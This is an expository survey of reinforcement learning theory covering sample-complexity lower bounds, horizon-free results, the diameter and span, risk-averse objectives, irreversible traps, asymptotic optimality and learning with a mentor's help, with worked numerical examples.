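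In the key lock, by contrast, a learner that doesn't find the right sequence receives no reward, but one that searches systematically finds it within 650 steps.

An environment can also be slow to learn even when failing to learn it loses a lot of reward. At ε = H/24, the coarsest accuracy that the theorem of Domingues and colleagues allows, the tree of 1,111,114 states still takes about 550 million episodes, and a learner that misses the better combination then loses H/12, or about 8, in reward per episode.

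The learner can lose even more if we change the tree slightly. Suppose we remove the waiting state and let one action at one leaf always lead to the good state, while every other action at every leaf leads to the bad one. With a million leaves and 10 actions at each, there are 10 million possibilities. No algorithm can do better than try them one at a time. If we place the good one at random, the learner needs five million episodes to have an even chance of finding it, and it earns nothing until it does.

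## When a longer horizon makes learning harder

The bound of H³SA/ε² episodes for the tree grows with the cube of the horizon, so at a fixed ε, making episodes ten times as long seems to require a thousand times as many. Other theorems show that the number of episodes need not depend on H, and still others that it must grow exponentially with H. These results are all correct, but they apply to settings that differ in whether the transition probabilities change from step to step, how the reward is scaled, and whether the agent keeps returning to the same states.

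### Where the factors of H come from

Two of the three factors of H come from the scale of the reward. The good state at the end of the tree gives a reward of 1 per step, so the value of a policy can grow in proportion to H, and a fixed ε becomes stricter as H increases. If we instead set ε to 1% of the maximum value at every horizon, ε also grows in proportion to H, and H²/ε² stays constant.

The third factor of H comes from the waiting state, which multiplies the number of combinations to test. Domingues and colleagues adapt their proof to fixed transition probabilities by removing the waiting state, so that every episode starts at the root. The learner then has LA combinations to test instead of WLA, and the bound falls to order H²SA/ε².

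The inequality from the proof shows how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy within 1% of H with 95% confidence in the tree with a million leaves and 10 actions. With the waiting state, it needs at least about 170 billion episodes of 100 steps, or 2.1 trillion episodes of 1,000 steps. Without the waiting state, the minimum is about 12 billion episodes of 100 steps or 14 billion of 1,000 steps, so a horizon ten times as long makes almost no difference.

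The table gives the lower bounds for each combination of assumptions, leaving out constants and logarithms. Dividing every reward by H turns the first two rows into the last two.

| Transition probabilities | Reward | Episodes to find an ε-optimal policy | Regret after K episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change with the step | At most 1 per step | H³SA/ε² | √(H³SAK) |
| Fixed | At most 1 per step | H²SA/ε² | √(H²SAK) |
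| Change with the step | At most 1 in total | HSA/ε² | √(HSAK) |
| Fixed | At most 1 in total | SA/ε² | √(SAK) |

### Learning without paying for the horizon

The last row contains no H, but it is only a lower bound, and for a long time no algorithm came near it when episodes were long. In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal posed this gap as an open problem. They compared long tasks with the contextual bandit, an MDP with H = 1 in which the agent sees a state, chooses one action and collects a reward. The contextual bandit already requires about SA/ε² episodes. They conjectured that longer tasks are harder even after rescaling, and that the number of episodes has to grow linearly with H.

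The conjecture was consistent with every algorithm then known. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) explain in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* that the best guarantees were the sum of SA/ε² and a term polynomial in H and proportional to 1/ε. The second term is negligible only if ε is below about 1/H. In a task of 1,000 steps, the agent would have to come within 0.1% of the maximum, which is more precision than most people would need.

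Papers also keep the total reward below 1 in two ways. Many limit the reward at each step to 1/H. Jiang and Agarwal preferred to limit only the sum, which allows an environment to give all the reward in one step. The difference matters for the key lock, which gives a reward only when it opens. If that reward could be at most 1/H, an agent that never opened the lock would already be ε-optimal for any ε above 1/H.

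Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture under this more general assumption. Their algorithm starts with a list of candidate policies, which contains an optimal policy for each MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards lie on a fine grid. The true MDP is close to one of these MDPs, so at least one policy on the list is near-optimal for it. The list is far too long to try every policy, but experience from one policy can help to evaluate another. The algorithm records each outcome it observes under the state and action that produced it. To simulate a new policy, it starts in the initial state, looks up a recorded outcome for the action the policy would take there, moves to the resulting state and repeats the process. It runs a policy in the real environment only when it has too few recorded outcomes to simulate it.

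The number of real episodes depends on the logarithm of the length of the list and is about S⁵A⁴(log H)³/ε³, ignoring other logarithmic factors. Lengthening the episodes from a thousand steps to a million multiplies this by about 8. The algorithm needs far too much computation to be practical, but its existence means that no lower bound can be polynomial in H. Later in 2020, Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Simon Du found an efficient algorithm whose regret is of order √(SAK log H) + S²A log H. The first term in this sum is close to the lower bound.

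Wang and colleagues had suggested that some logarithmic dependence on H might be unavoidable. Li, Wang and Yang (2021) proved in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* that it isn't. Part of their argument shows that long episodes are simpler than they look, because any reward the agent can collect more than once must be small. Suppose the agent can take a certain action in a certain state twice in one episode. Then a loop of at most S steps leads back to the same state and action, and an agent that keeps following it has some chance of collecting the same reward at least H/(2S) times. Since the total can't exceed 1, that reward is at most 2S/H. With 10 states and a million steps, any reward above 0.00002 must come from a state and action that can occur only once in an episode.

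The algorithm of Li and colleagues needs (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ episodes, which is independent of H but exponential in the number of states. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and an exponent of exactly S, the numerator is 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. With a generative model, about S⁶A⁴/ε³ batches of H samples are enough. Li and colleagues count in batches because any algorithm needs at least on the order of H samples. The number of steps therefore still grows with H, even though the number of episodes does not.

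Zhang, Ji and Du made the cost polynomial in S in 2022, with regret of order √(S⁹A³K). Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, then brought the main term down to the lower bound. With high probability, and ignoring logarithms of S, A, K and 1/δ, the regret of their algorithm is at most about

√(SAK) + S⁸A³,

compared with a lower bound of order √(SAK). They assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, and that rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 in any episode. The agent also knows the reward function, though they don't regard learning it as a serious obstacle.

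The difficulty they had to overcome is that the value of a state depends on how many steps remain. From a single estimate of where an action leads, the learner has to compute averages of H different value functions. Guarding against an error in each of these averages separately introduces a factor of log H, and guarding against errors for every conceivable value function introduces a factor of S. Zhou and colleagues avoid both by using the fact that having more time left never lowers the value of a state. Suppose we round every value down to a multiple of 0.1. As time runs out, the rounded value of each state can drop at most 10 times, so 1,000 states can go through at most 10,001 different rounded value functions, whether the episode lasts a thousand steps or a trillion. (Their actual rounding is more careful, because this simple version can exaggerate how much the values vary.)

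The term S⁸A³ doesn't grow with K, but for 1,000 states and 10 actions it is 10²⁷. Regret cannot exceed K when the total reward in an episode is at most 1, so the guarantee gives no information about the first 10²⁷ episodes, which would take about 32 billion years at a billion episodes per second. The main term exceeds S⁸A³ only after about 10⁵⁰ episodes. The corresponding term in the 2020 guarantee, S²A log H, is only about 140 million for episodes of a million steps, and the older guarantee is better until K reaches about 10⁴⁹.

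The new result shows that, in principle, a long task needs no more episodes than a one-step task in the worst case. This holds when the transitions are fixed, the number of states is modest, K is large enough, and we measure accuracy as a share of the total reward.

### When states rarely recur

When an episode has more steps than there are states, the agent has to revisit some states, and what it learned on earlier visits is still useful. But in many tasks the number of states, S, grows with the length of the task, and the agent almost never sees the same state twice.

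In the key lock with 20 states and 4 actions, a wrong action sends the agent back to the first state, so it finds out about each mistake immediately. Suppose instead that wrong actions have no visible effect, and the agent learns only after 20 choices whether the whole sequence was right. If the state is the record of all choices so far, the states form a tree with 4²⁰ endings. The agent has to try about 550 billion sequences on average before it finds the right one, although the horizon and the number of actions are the same.

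Bounds that are linear in S are useless for such environments. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that an agent with a generative model can avoid any dependence on S, even if there are infinitely many states. Their algorithm doesn't compute a complete policy. It chooses an action only for the state the agent is in, as follows:

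- It calls the simulator C times for each action, which gives AC sampled next states.
- It does the same from each of those states, and so on to a depth of H steps. Here H is the number of steps after which discounting makes later rewards negligible.
- It works backwards through this tree, averaging over the samples for each action and keeping the best action at each state.
- It takes the best action at the root, observes the next state and builds a new tree from there.

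The required C depends on the accuracy, the discount factor and the number of actions, but not on the number of states. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. Kakade points out that the sampled tree is in general a terrible model of the environment. When the agent takes its chosen action, it usually lands in a state that wasn't in the tree. But the algorithm needs only the average value of the next states, and a modest sample is enough to estimate that.

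Choosing a single action takes about (AC)^H calls to the simulator. With A = 2 actions, C = 10 samples and a depth of H = 10, that is about 10 trillion calls. To guarantee ε = 1 at γ = 0.9, the theorem uses much larger values of C and H, which lead to roughly 10⁸⁷⁰ calls.

Kearns and colleagues note that when the same state appears several times at one level of the tree, the algorithm can merge the copies. If the agent can reach only N states from its current one, the merged tree is never wider than N and has at most about NH nodes for a horizon of H steps. The tree therefore grows exponentially with the horizon only when states seldom repeat.

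They also proved that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in general. In their proof, an algorithm must find a reward placed at random on one of the 2^H leaves of a binary tree of depth H. H is the largest depth at which the reward is still worth ε after discounting. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, H is 229, and 2²²⁹ is about 10⁶⁹. The lower bound holds even if the agent has a simulator that can jump straight to any state.

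Kakade concluded that, in general, the number of samples must depend on either S or A^H, and that this dependence is intrinsic to the problem. An algorithm that keeps a table of states needs more samples as S grows, but the number grows only polynomially with the horizon, while sparse sampling needs a number that is independent of S but exponential in the horizon.

In supervised learning, a classifier doesn't necessarily need more data when there are more possible inputs, because it only has to do well on inputs like those in its training data. A reinforcement learning agent has to do well in the states that a good policy would visit, and at the start it doesn't know which ones they are. Kakade's thesis contains two algorithms that get this information from the designer, as a probability distribution over states. The amount of data they need is polynomial in the horizon H and independent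 of the number of states S. However, they guarantee only that changing a single action can't improve the final policy much, on average over the designer's distribution. If good policies visit states that this distribution makes unlikely, the final policy may be poor.

The same trade appears in the lower bound of Domingues and colleagues when the tree is too deep for the episode. In that case they build a smaller tree that fits, and merge the remaining states with the good and bad states. The general bound is of order

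min(S, A^(H/3−2)) × H³A log(1/δ) / ε² episodes.

With 10 actions, the bound stops growing at 10⁸ states in 30-step episodes and at 10¹⁸ states in 60-step episodes. Every three additional steps multiply the limit by 10. The exponent is H/3 rather than H because the proof uses a third of the episode for waiting and another third for collecting the reward.

This is compatible with the horizon-free results, which hold S constant while H grows. If S grows exponentially with the length of the task, a bound of SA/ε² does too, even though H does not appear in it.

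### Unbroken experience and the diameter

An agent that learns from one unbroken stream of experience has no episodes and no H. Theorists often judge it by its average reward per step in the long run. Its regret after T steps is then T times the best possible long-run average, minus the total reward it has earned.

The diameter D replaces the horizon. It is the longest expected time to travel from one state to another when the agent uses the best policy for that trip. The factory machine has a diameter of 2, because running it at the fast setting breaks it after two steps on average, and repairing it takes one step. If the agent can enter a state it can never leave, the diameter is infinite.

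In 2010 Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer proved that every algorithm has some MDP on which its expected regret is at least of order √(DSAT). *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) gives the exact form of the bound as 0.015√(DSAT). It holds when S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log S / log A, and T is at least DSA.

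Shihab and colleagues prove a similar bound with an environment made of S/2 pairs of states. Each pair has a bad state with no reward and a good state with a reward of 1 per step. The probability of moving between the two is about 2/D per step in either direction, except that one action in one of the bad states is slightly more likely to lead to the good state. Other actions let the agent move between pairs.

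A rough calculation shows where D comes from. A round trip between a bad state and a good state takes about D steps, so the agent makes about T/D trips in T steps. Each trip is like one play on one of about SA slot machines, with a prize of order D because the agent typically stays in the good state for about D steps. The worst-case regret for n plays on SA machines with prizes of size D is about D√(SAn), which equals √(DSAT) when n = T/D. A larger diameter increases regret because the agent has fewer trips to learn from and more reward at stake on each.

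In episodic problems where the transition probabilities are the same at every step and each step's reward is at most 1, the lower bound on regret is H√(SAK). Since the number of episodes K is T/H, this equals √(HSAT), which has the same form as the earlier bound, with H in place of D.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 100, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer's lower bound on regret is 150,000 after 100 million steps, or 0.0015 per step. The upper bound for their algorithm, UCRL2, is much looser, at 34DS√(AT log(T/δ)). In this example, with δ = 0.05, it exceeds the number of steps, T, until T reaches about 4.5 quadrillion. Shihab and colleagues raise the constant in the lower bound from 0.015 to 0.02 under moderate conditions and to 0.029 under stricter ones, so better algorithms must close most of the remaining gap between the bounds.

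Later algorithms have done much better, partly by replacing the diameter with a quantity called the span. The span is how much more total reward an optimal agent collects over the long run if it starts in the best state rather than the worst. For the factory machine, the best long-run policy is to stay on slow and earn 0.8 per step. An agent that starts with a broken machine loses one step of that reward, so the span is 0.8, while the diameter is 2. The span is never larger than the diameter, and it can be much smaller if distant states are no better than nearby ones. According to Shihab and colleagues, an algorithm that Victor Boone and Zihan Zhang published in 2024 has regret of order √(span × SAT), apart from a logarithmic factor, and doesn't need to be given the span in advance.

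### Exact rates with a generative model

With a generative model, the agent doesn't have to travel, but the horizon still affects how many samples it needs. In November 2026 Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, determined these numbers up to constant factors. The method they analyze is the simplest one available. The learner draws the same number of samples for every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and computes the best policy for the estimated MDP as if it were the real one. The number of samples needed for an ε-optimal policy is of order

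- SA log(SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²) for discounted reward,
- SA × (span + 1) × log(SA/δ) / ε² for average reward, in terms of the span,
- SA × D × log(SA/δ) / ε² for average reward, in terms of the diameter.

The cube in the discounted case has nearly the same explanation as the cube in the tree. Two factors of 1/(1−γ) come from the scale of the values, which go up to 1/(1−γ). The third comes from counting single steps instead of episodes. Suppose there are 1,000 states and 10 actions, and we want a policy within 1% of the maximum. Ignoring the logarithm and constants, the formula gives 10¹⁰ samples for γ = 0.99, where ε = 1, and 10¹¹ for γ = 0.999, where ε = 10. If we group the samples into blocks as long as the discount horizon, both cases require 100 million blocks.

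Earlier analyses had either extra logarithmic factors or a restricted range of ε, whereas Zurek and Chen's discounted result covers every ε up to 1/(1−γ). Their matching lower bounds apply to learners that decide in advance how many samples to draw for each state and action. A learner that adapts its sampling to the results so far might do slightly better, because the known lower bounds for such learners contain log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ). In the example above, with δ = 0.05, the two logarithms differ by a factor of about 4. An older proof was meant to establish the larger logarithm for adaptive learners too, in the related task of estimating the optimal values, but Zurek and Chen report gaps in it.

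### Risk-averse objectives

All of these results concern the average total reward. An agent that cares about risk can face exponential growth again, even with few states and a generative model.

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, study an agent that replaces the average value X of the next state, at every step, with

−(1/β) log E[e^(−βX)].

For positive β this quantity is below the average and the agent is risk-averse. For negative β it is above the average and the agent seeks risk. As β approaches zero, the ordinary average returns. Mortensen and Talebi proved that any algorithm needs at least about

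SA e^(|β|/(1−γ)) / (ε²β²)

samples in the worst case, ignoring logarithms.

This is because extremely rare events can determine the value of an action. Let γ = 0.99 and β = 1, and suppose an action almost always leads to a state worth 100, but leads to a state worth 0 with probability p. If p is e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², the average value is still almost exactly 100, but the risk-averse value is 50. A learner that has never seen the bad outcome will overestimate the action by 50, and would need about 10²² samples to see that outcome once.

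Mortensen and Talebi's guarantee for the algorithm they analyzed had twice the exponent of their lower bound. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) showed in October that the same algorithm has a guarantee with the smaller exponent, which leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds that is polynomial in 1/(1−γ). With a discount horizon of 100, the exponential factor is about 10⁴³ for β = 1 but only 2.7 for β = 0.01.

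## Mistakes that cannot be undone

All the lower bounds so far are finite. A learner may need more episodes than anyone could run, but with enough data it would eventually do well. In some environments even unlimited data is not enough, because one action puts good reward permanently out of reach and the learner can't find out which action it is without taking it.

Suppose there are again two doors, but now the learner goes through the door it opens and can't come back. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a room that gives 0. The learner starts in a hallway, which gives ½ per step for as long as it stays. It can't tell from the hallway whether it is in world one, where the good room is on the left, or world two, where the good room is on the right.

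A learner that opens a door at step t earns (t−1)/2 before that step in each world. In the remaining T−t+1 steps, it earns 1 per step in one world and nothing in the other. Its rewards in the two worlds add up to (t−1) + (T−t+1) = T. A learner that never opens a door earns T/2 in each world, again T in total. An optimal policy earns T in each world, or 2T in total, so every learner's regrets in the two worlds add up to T. If the learner chooses at random, its expected regrets also add up to T. So every algorithm has an expected regret of at least T/2 in at least one of the two worlds.

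The loss is at least 500,000 after a million steps and at least 500 million after a billion. The average loss per step never falls below ½, whereas it would approach zero if regret were of order √T. Waiting doesn't help, because the hallway provides no information about the doors.

The room that gives 0 reward is a trap, a state or set of states that the agent can't leave and where it can't get good reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a similar example in which one action is safe, the other is fatal, and the agent doesn't know which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The problem arises only when the agent has to learn from a single run of its own experience, without resets. With a generative model, the agent could learn which door leads to the trap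 by querying one of them.

### How standard guarantees avoid traps

The most common solution is to assume that there are no traps. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) describes several versions of this assumption. In an ergodic MDP, the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy. In a communicating MDP, some policy leads from any state to any other, which makes the diameter finite. The factory machine is communicating but not ergodic, because a running machine kept on the slow setting never breaks. A weakly communicating MDP may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy, such as a warm-up period. The two-door example meets none of these conditions, because neither room leads to the other.

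REGAL is an algorithm for weakly communicating MDPs. Like UCRL2, it keeps a set of MDPs consistent with its data and plans for one of them. UCRL2 chooses the MDP with the highest possible average reward, while REGAL first subtracts a penalty proportional to the span. Its regret is of order span × S√(AT), ignoring logarithms, but the practical version requires an upper bound on the span.

The span can be finite even when the diameter is infinite, because an irreversible move does no harm if it leads to the best state. In an example from Bartlett and Tewari, the agent can move from one state to another with slightly higher reward, but never back. If the rewards are 0.9 and 1, and the move succeeds with probability 0.01 per step, the span is 0.1/0.01 = 10.

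The assumption that there are no traps excludes any environment in which the agent can break something permanently. An algorithm that relies on this assumption can also be dangerous in environments where the assumption is false. R-MAX gives every untried action the highest possible value, so in the hallway it would soon go through one of the doors. Kosoy notes that algorithms with sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter.

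Resets also solve the problem. If the learner returns to the hallway after every H steps, it can pick a door at random, remember what was behind it, and lose at most H in total. But somebody must be able to restore the starting state and be willing to accept each failure. Kosoy points out that such failures are unacceptable with an expensive spacecraft or in surgery, unless a simulator reproduces everything that matters.

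A third approach is to judge the agent only against what is still possible from the state it has reached. The PAC-MDP count for an unbroken stream works this way, and in the hallway it favors recklessness. A learner that immediately opens a door at random makes at most one mistake, even if it then earns nothing forever, while a learner that stays in the hallway makes one at every step.

### Environments without a list of states

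Outside MDPs, the next observation and reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 only when the agent correctly says whether the current step number is prime. The history grows with every step, so the agent is never in exactly the same situation twice and can't learn by counting what happened on earlier visits.

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the number of states with the number of possible environments. Their learner knows that its environment is one of N candidates, but these can be of any kind. It keeps a list of candidates that are still plausible and proceeds as follows:

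- It looks for the two candidates and the policy for which the predicted rewards differ most.
- If they differ by more than ε/4, it follows that policy for several discount horizons and compares the reward it collects with both predictions.
- It removes a candidate from the list once that candidate's accumulated errors are too large to be chance.
- If the remaining candidates nearly agree, it follows the optimal policy for one of them.

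If the environment is one of N candidates, then with high probability the learner is more than ε short of optimal on at most about N/(ε²(1−γ)³) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For some classes of N environments, no algorithm can do substantially better. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is a million steps per candidate, and 20 unknown yes-or-no facts about the environment produce a million candidates. The bound is far too high for tabular MDPs, because one observation can rule out many candidates at once.

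The count of suboptimal steps is also relative to the history the agent has reached. Lattimore and colleagues note that in some classes of environments, the algorithm with the lowest count would go straight into a trap, where it would never be suboptimal again. They regard this as a failure of the criterion.

The method extends to an infinite class if the class can be divided into a finite number of groups, each containing only similar environments. The class of all computable environments, those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, can't be divided this way, and no algorithm has a finite bound for it. The remaining question for that class is whether an agent can at least do well eventually.

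### Optimality in the limit

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards of asymptotic optimality. Both use the gap between the best discounted value available from the current history and the value of the agent's own policy, with values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time goes to zero in every such environment, which allows serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough. An agent that has walked into the bad room meets both standards, because the gap compares its policy only with what is still achievable from there.

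Even so, no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. To see why, let γ = 0.99 and suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of ½ and the only other action, "down", always gives 0. The next 29 steps account for about a quarter of the total discount weight, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" 29 times in a row. Suppose it has no such runs after step 5,000.

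Another environment is the same up to step 5,000. After that, the 29th "down" in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later "down". The agent never discovers this, so it sees the same rewards as before and its value is at most ½. Choosing "down" from now on would be worth about 0.75, so the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value never falls below about ¼. To be optimal in the original environment, the agent has to stop exploring, and it then can't notice that the environment has changed.

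This argument need not apply to an agent that explores at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes one that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead. The probability of exploring goes to zero, so the agent loses less and less reward by exploring, but there is no fixed step after which it is certain not to explore.

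The weak standard is easier to meet. Lattimore and Hutter's agent starts a burst of random actions at step t with probability 1/t, and the burst lasts about log t steps. In the first million steps, it starts about 14 bursts, none much longer than 14 steps. Between bursts, it acts optimally for the first environment on its list that is consistent with its history. This agent isn't computable, and no deterministic program can meet even the weak standard. For any such program, some environment runs a copy of it and gives a reward of 1 only for actions the program doesn't choose.

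### Why exploring everything is fatal

These standards don't penalize an agent for falling into a trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that meeting these standards can make such a fall inevitable. They assume that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment and that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1.

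The main step in the proof shows that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. More precisely, for any computable policy, any number of steps m, and any situation that keeps recurring and that a program can recognize, the agent will follow that policy for m steps from that situation infinitely many times.

Suppose it did so only five times. Then consider an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth attempt, and from then on pays the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, and the agent's experience can never rule it out because the agent never makes the sixth attempt. Each time the agent is one step away from completing that attempt, the best available value in this environment is 1. Its own value stays clearly below 1, because there is no heaven in the true environment and the agent behaves identically in both.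 The gap therefore doesn't go to zero, which contradicts the assumption. (The full proof works up from m = 1 by induction, to show that the agent keeps getting to that last step.)

Suppose a recurring situation gives the agent a way to destroy itself within k steps with a probability of at least 1%. The agent tries it repeatedly. After 1,000 tries, its chance of survival is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and it approaches zero as the tries continue. So with probability 1, either the agent is eventually destroyed or it loses all such opportunities. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since an advanced real-world agent with no way to destroy itself would have lost many other abilities too. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, except that the opportunities may become rare instead of disappearing.

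The theorem sets no time limit, so destruction might come very late. The theorem also depends on the agent never ruling out any computable environment, however strange. For example, an agent that can rule out that the sixth jump off a cliff leads to paradise has no reason to jump.

### Letting a prior decide

A Bayesian agent can dismiss such ideas. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. It updates these probabilities as it learns and chooses the policy with the highest expected value, called the Bayes-optimal policy. The best-known theoretical example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its prior covers all computable environments.

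Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such an agent stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it never switches to 1. At the beginning, there is a 25% chance that it already gives 1. With γ = 0.9, trying it once and giving up if it fails is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875 on the rescaled measure, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give 1 is only 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up. If the action switches to 1 at step 200, the agent gets only half the available reward from then on. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal, although its decision to give up was reasonable given what it knew.

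How well a Bayes-optimal agent does depends on its prior. An agent that gives the left room a 90% chance of being the good one goes left and expects a regret of T/10. If the left room is the bad one, its regret is T, and no evidence available before the choice could have corrected it.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how strongly AIXI's behavior can depend on its prior. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is a "hell" environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. A new prior can mix the two, with weight 100/101 on the hell environment and 1/101 on the ordinary prior. Both make the same predictions while the agent follows the policy, so no observation changes these weights. Deviating is worth at most 1/101, because the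 hell environment then gives no reward and the value under the ordinary prior is at most 1. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it is worth more than 0.01 under the ordinary prior.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows it and does worse than random guessing. AIXI is still Bayes-optimal, and the new prior still gives every computable environment some probability.

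They also showed that Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any two policies that act differently, there is a computable environment that rewards the first and punishes the second, so every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

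Extra exploration can correct a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one way to explore more, Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. But Cohen and colleagues show that such an agent also tries everything, including actions that might destroy it. An agent that learns only from its own actions must either trust its prior about some dangers or test them.

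### Advice from a trusted agent

A third possibility is to learn from someone who already knows what is dangerous. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor choose the next action and observe the result. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and, in every state, takes a long-term optimal action with more than some minimum probability. In the hallway, a sane advisor never opens the bad door. If it opens the good door with a probability of at least 10% at each step, an agent that keeps delegating gets there after at most 10 steps on average and loses at most about 5 in total.

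Kosoy's algorithm has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behavior. It regularly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis that is still plausible rules out the advisor taking that action. If one does, the algorithm delegates the choice to the advisor.

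Total regret is of order (1−γ)^(−3/4), compared with a maximum of 1/(1−γ), and the number of delegations is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, a discount horizon of 100 million steps gives a regret of about a million and about 100 delegations. The agent can do much better than its advisor, which may choose badly most of the time as long as it avoids traps. However, the constants grow with the number of hypotheses, and the theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

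Cohen and colleagues extended the idea to all computable environments with an agent called Mentee, which defers to a mentor when it expects to learn enough from doing so. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it is not guaranteed to reach the optimum.

An agent also has to recognize when it needs help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This is true even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty and advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. The paper gives an algorithm that asks less and less often if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

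Their later work with Liévano-Karim covers MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. The agent asks for help when it is considering an action that the mentor has not recommended in any sufficiently similar situation. Its average loss relative to the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks. If n numbers describe a situation, the agent asks on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions in T steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10. An agent in a complicated environment may therefore need a lot of supervision before it becomes self-sufficient.

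### When the agent never observes its reward

An environment can be impossible to learn even if every action is reversible. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example with a good state worth 1, a bad state worth 0 and a starting state worth ½. In one world, the plus action always leads to the good state and the minus action to the bad one. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. The agent can switch between the good and bad states at any time, but all states look the same and it never sees its reward.

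If the agent chooses plus with probability p, it loses an average of 1−p per step in one world and p in the other. As with the two doors, the losses add up to 1 per step, so regret is linear in at least one world. Here the agent can never learn which world it is in, whereas in the hallway it could find out, but only when it was too late. A mentor who demonstrated the right action would solve this problem too.

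Kosoy's solution is to restrict rewards to ones the agent could estimate by some experiment, even if the experiment means giving up some reward. A robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It doesn't see its reward as it sorts, but it can find out by weighing a ball. Kosoy proved that the average regret per step goes to zero as the discount horizon grows, provided that such experiments take a bounded time on average and the class of possible reward functions isn't too complex. The theorem is about regret averaged over a prior, in environments where the agent can see the state.

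## Environments that keep changing or exceed the agent's memory

An agent that sees every reward in an environment without traps may still fall short of optimal forever. There are three possible reasons, which are easy to confuse because each produces a gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward.

The agent may have too little data. After 1,000 episodes in the tree with a million leaves, it has tried at most 1,000 combinations, and more episodes would help.

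An agent may fall short of optimality because it has too little memory or computing power. Suppose a light flashes green or red at random at the start of each episode, and ten steps later the agent earns 1 if it presses the button of the same color. An agent that remembers only its latest observation will press the right button half the time, however many episodes it trains for.

The environment may also keep changing. Suppose a reward is behind one of two doors, and after every 100 episodes a coin toss decides which door it will be behind next. Even an agent that has a perfect memory and knows this schedule has to guess at the start of each block of 100 episodes.

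### Measuring change

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, measure how much an environment changes by its variation budget, B. For each step of an episode, they compute how much the average reward of each state and action changes by the next episode, and take the largest change. They do the same for transition probabilities, summing the absolute changes over the possible next states, and add the two results. B is the total over all steps and episodes.

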